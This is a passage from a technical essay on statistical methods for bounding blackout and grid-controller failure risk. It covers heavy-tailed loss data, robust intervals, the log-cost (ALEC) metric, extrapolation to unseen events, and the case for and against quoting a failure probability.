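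Every robust bound depends on a distance that the tester has to choose. Past data can help the tester choose it for ordinary changes in demand, but they can't show how far next year's rare events will depart from the model. With the Wasserstein distance, the tester must also decide how many megawatts of changed demand equal one lost line.

### When a few blackouts account for most of the loss

A 300 MW blackout and a 30,000 MW blackout count equally toward failure probability. Average loss reflects the difference in size, but a few very large events can dominate the average.

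Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, examined 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW over 22 years on the western North American grid. They fitted a curve to the blackout sizes and drew 200,000 artificial blackouts from it, which had a mean size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. At about five blackouts a year, a one-year average came within 500 MW of the true mean only 15 percent of the time, and a ten-year average slightly more than half the time.

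Their estimate of total risk depends heavily on events that may never have happened. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole western grid, about 150,000 MW, doubled the estimated risk from blackouts above 1,000 MW. When they assumed that costs grow with the 1.5th power of the load lost, which they consider the best available approximation, the estimated risk increased almost fivefold.

A finite simulation campaign can give unreliable estimates of how likely large blackouts are. Guo and colleagues repeated a campaign of 2,000 direct cascade runs ten times on their 300-node grid. The estimated probabilities varied widely, and the runs contained few losses above 800 MW. Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger (2012), in *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach*, simulated about 1,000 years and calculated confidence intervals for the yearly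 number of blackouts above each size. By their formula, if no blackout exceeded a given size in 1,000 simulated years, blackouts above that size could still occur as often as once in about 330 years.

Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, developed a more cautious interval for the average loss:

1. Sort the n observed losses and add the smallest and largest losses that are possible at all. This gives n + 1 gaps between neighbouring values.
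2. Divide the total probability among the gaps at random, with all divisions equally likely.
3. Calculate the average loss twice, once with all the probability at the lower end of each gap and once with all of it at the upper end.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. For a 95 percent interval, take the value that 2.5 percent of the low averages fall below and the value that 2.5 percent of the high averages exceed.

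In a test on samples of 50 from a skewed distribution with a 1 percent chance of an extreme loss, a standard 95 percent interval (Student's t) contained the true mean only 68.9 percent of the time, because most samples included no extreme loss or just one. A robust interval contained it 98.8 percent of the time, but its upper end was typically about twice as high.

Simulation runs can put an upper bound on the average loss only if the largest possible loss is finite. Otherwise, an unseen event of tiny probability could cause an unlimited loss. In the simplest case, where no run fails, the bound is the largest possible loss multiplied by the zero-failure bound on the probability of failure. If 3,000 runs lose no load and a city can lose at most 300 MW, then with 95 percent confidence the average loss is at most 0.1 percent of 300 MW, or 0.3 MW.

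Tindemans and Strbac also estimated the cascade risk on an artificial grid with 1,000 nodes, using 10,000 simulations for each number of lost lines from two to five. The interval for the expected loss ran from 0.3 to 11 millionths of total demand, a 35-fold range. They allowed for a total blackout whenever more than five lines fail, but this added almost nothing, because the probability of that many failures is only 7 in 100 million if outages are independent. Shared causes could make it far more likely, and the interval doesn't cover the error from assuming independence.

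### Logarithms of the cost

*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) avoids estimating the average cost of large blackouts. Ahmad and Dobson fitted power laws to the costliest 5 or 10 percent of outage events at five US distribution utilities. In these fits, the probability that a cost exceeds c is proportional to c^(−α), with α between 0.73 and 1.47. Such a power law has an infinite mean if α is 1 or less, and a finite mean but an infinite standard deviation if α is between 1 and 2.

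Real costs have a limit, so Ahmad and Dobson capped them at the cost of a month-long total blackout. This made the mean cost finite, but it was still very uncertain. Four of the utilities would need at least a hundred times as many events to estimate the mean as accurately as they could estimate the proposed alternative, the average log event cost (ALEC). ALEC is the mean of log₁₀(cost) over the large events.

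Suppose three large events cost $10, $100 and $1,000 per customer. Their mean is $370 and their ALEC is 2. A fourth event of $100,000 raises the mean to about $25,000 but the ALEC only to 2.75.

The ALEC is stable because it gives less weight to the largest losses, but those may be the losses that worry the operator most. It can also rise when a controller reduces losses. For example, preventing only the $10 event raises the ALEC of the first three events from 2 to 2.5. Ahmad and Dobson recommend reporting the ALEC together with the probability of a large event, which would fall in this case.

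They, like Carreras and colleagues, also advise against using conditional value at risk, the average of the worst few percent of losses. Tindemans and Strbac can bound it if the losses have a cap. Both positions can be right, because a valid bound may still be too wide to be useful.

### Beyond the historical record

Statistics can estimate how often an event larger than any on record will occur, if the tail of the distribution keeps its shape. Carreras and colleagues report that the western grid has a blackout above 10,000 MW about every 11 years, and they estimate the power-law exponent α at 0.98 ± 0.10. If the power law continues, a blackout above 100,000 MW should occur about every 105 years, with a range of 83 to 132. That range is misleadingly narrow because it covers only the error in α. No blackout has covered the whole western grid, and Carreras and colleagues say it is unclear whether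 such events are merely rare or extremely unlikely. The same doubt applies to extreme-value fits for weather. Tindemans and Strbac mention "dragon kings", very rare events that extrapolation may miss because they differ in kind from other large events.

Estimating how often a new combination of familiar events occurs requires an assumption about how the events depend on each other. Suppose severe cold occurs in 1 percent of hours and a gas interruption in 0.1 percent. If they are independent, they coincide in 1 hour in 100,000, or about five minutes a year. If gas fails only in severe cold, they coincide in 1 hour in 1,000, or almost nine hours a year. Without any assumption, the tester knows only that the total is between zero and nine hours a year. That upper bound may be enough if the controller copes with each event separately and fails only when they coincide.

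If the simulator lacks a mechanism, such as data centres disconnecting, then no number of clean runs can bound how much that mechanism adds to d or s in the earlier sum. Experience on the real grid can help a little. Ten years without the event puts an upper bound of about 0.3 a year on its rate, but only if the equipment hasn't changed in that time.

Large blackouts probably often involve mechanisms that the simulation lacks. Ren and Dobson note that real cascades often include unanticipated interactions, partly because engineers work hard to prevent the ones they anticipate.

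### Whether to quote a number anyway

An operator has to decide whether to install a controller and how much to spend on backup, even without an estimate of the risk. Bell (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, calls it "extremely difficult" to model the probability of a regional or national shutdown, because such events are rare and each takes a different path. Bell proposes questioning experts in a structured way. The result is still a judgement, but other people can examine and dispute it.

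Rarity alone is not a good reason to give up on estimating an event's probability. *WARNING* (2010), a paper about uncertainty in finance, argues that rare events seem hopeless only when the approach is purely statistical. With 20 years of data, the estimated yearly probability of a 1-in-50-year event has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% probability itself. Physics can do much better for some events, such as eclipses, which astronomers predict from orbital motion rather than past frequency. Grid simulations also rest on physical laws.

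Simulated failure rates are more reliable for comparing controllers than for estimating absolute probabilities. If two controllers face the same scenarios and one fails four times as often, an error in the assumed storm frequency may affect both rates in much the same way. The comparison can still be wrong if scenarios missing from the campaign would cause more failures for one controller than the other.

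The main argument against quoting a failure probability for a grid controller is that people will repeat it without its conditions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed estimates of the risk of an extreme solar storm, which could damage power grids. It considered two studies based on extreme-value theory the best grounded, but the most influential estimate outside academia came from another study, which put the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 at 12 percent per decade. A precise figure for a controller could spread in the same way, and would also give developers a target to tune for.

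Giving a number is easier to justify when it describes the test rather than the future of the grid. A tester could write: "The controller did not fail in 3,000 independent one-day scenarios, so its failure probability is at most 0.1 percent per day with 95 percent confidence, provided that outages follow the Bonneville frequencies and the power flow model is accurate. We did not simulate overvoltage trips or data centres that disconnect." An operator who wants the probability of a real blackout would have to add an allowance for the events that were not simulated, and that allowance may well be larger than 0.1 percent.
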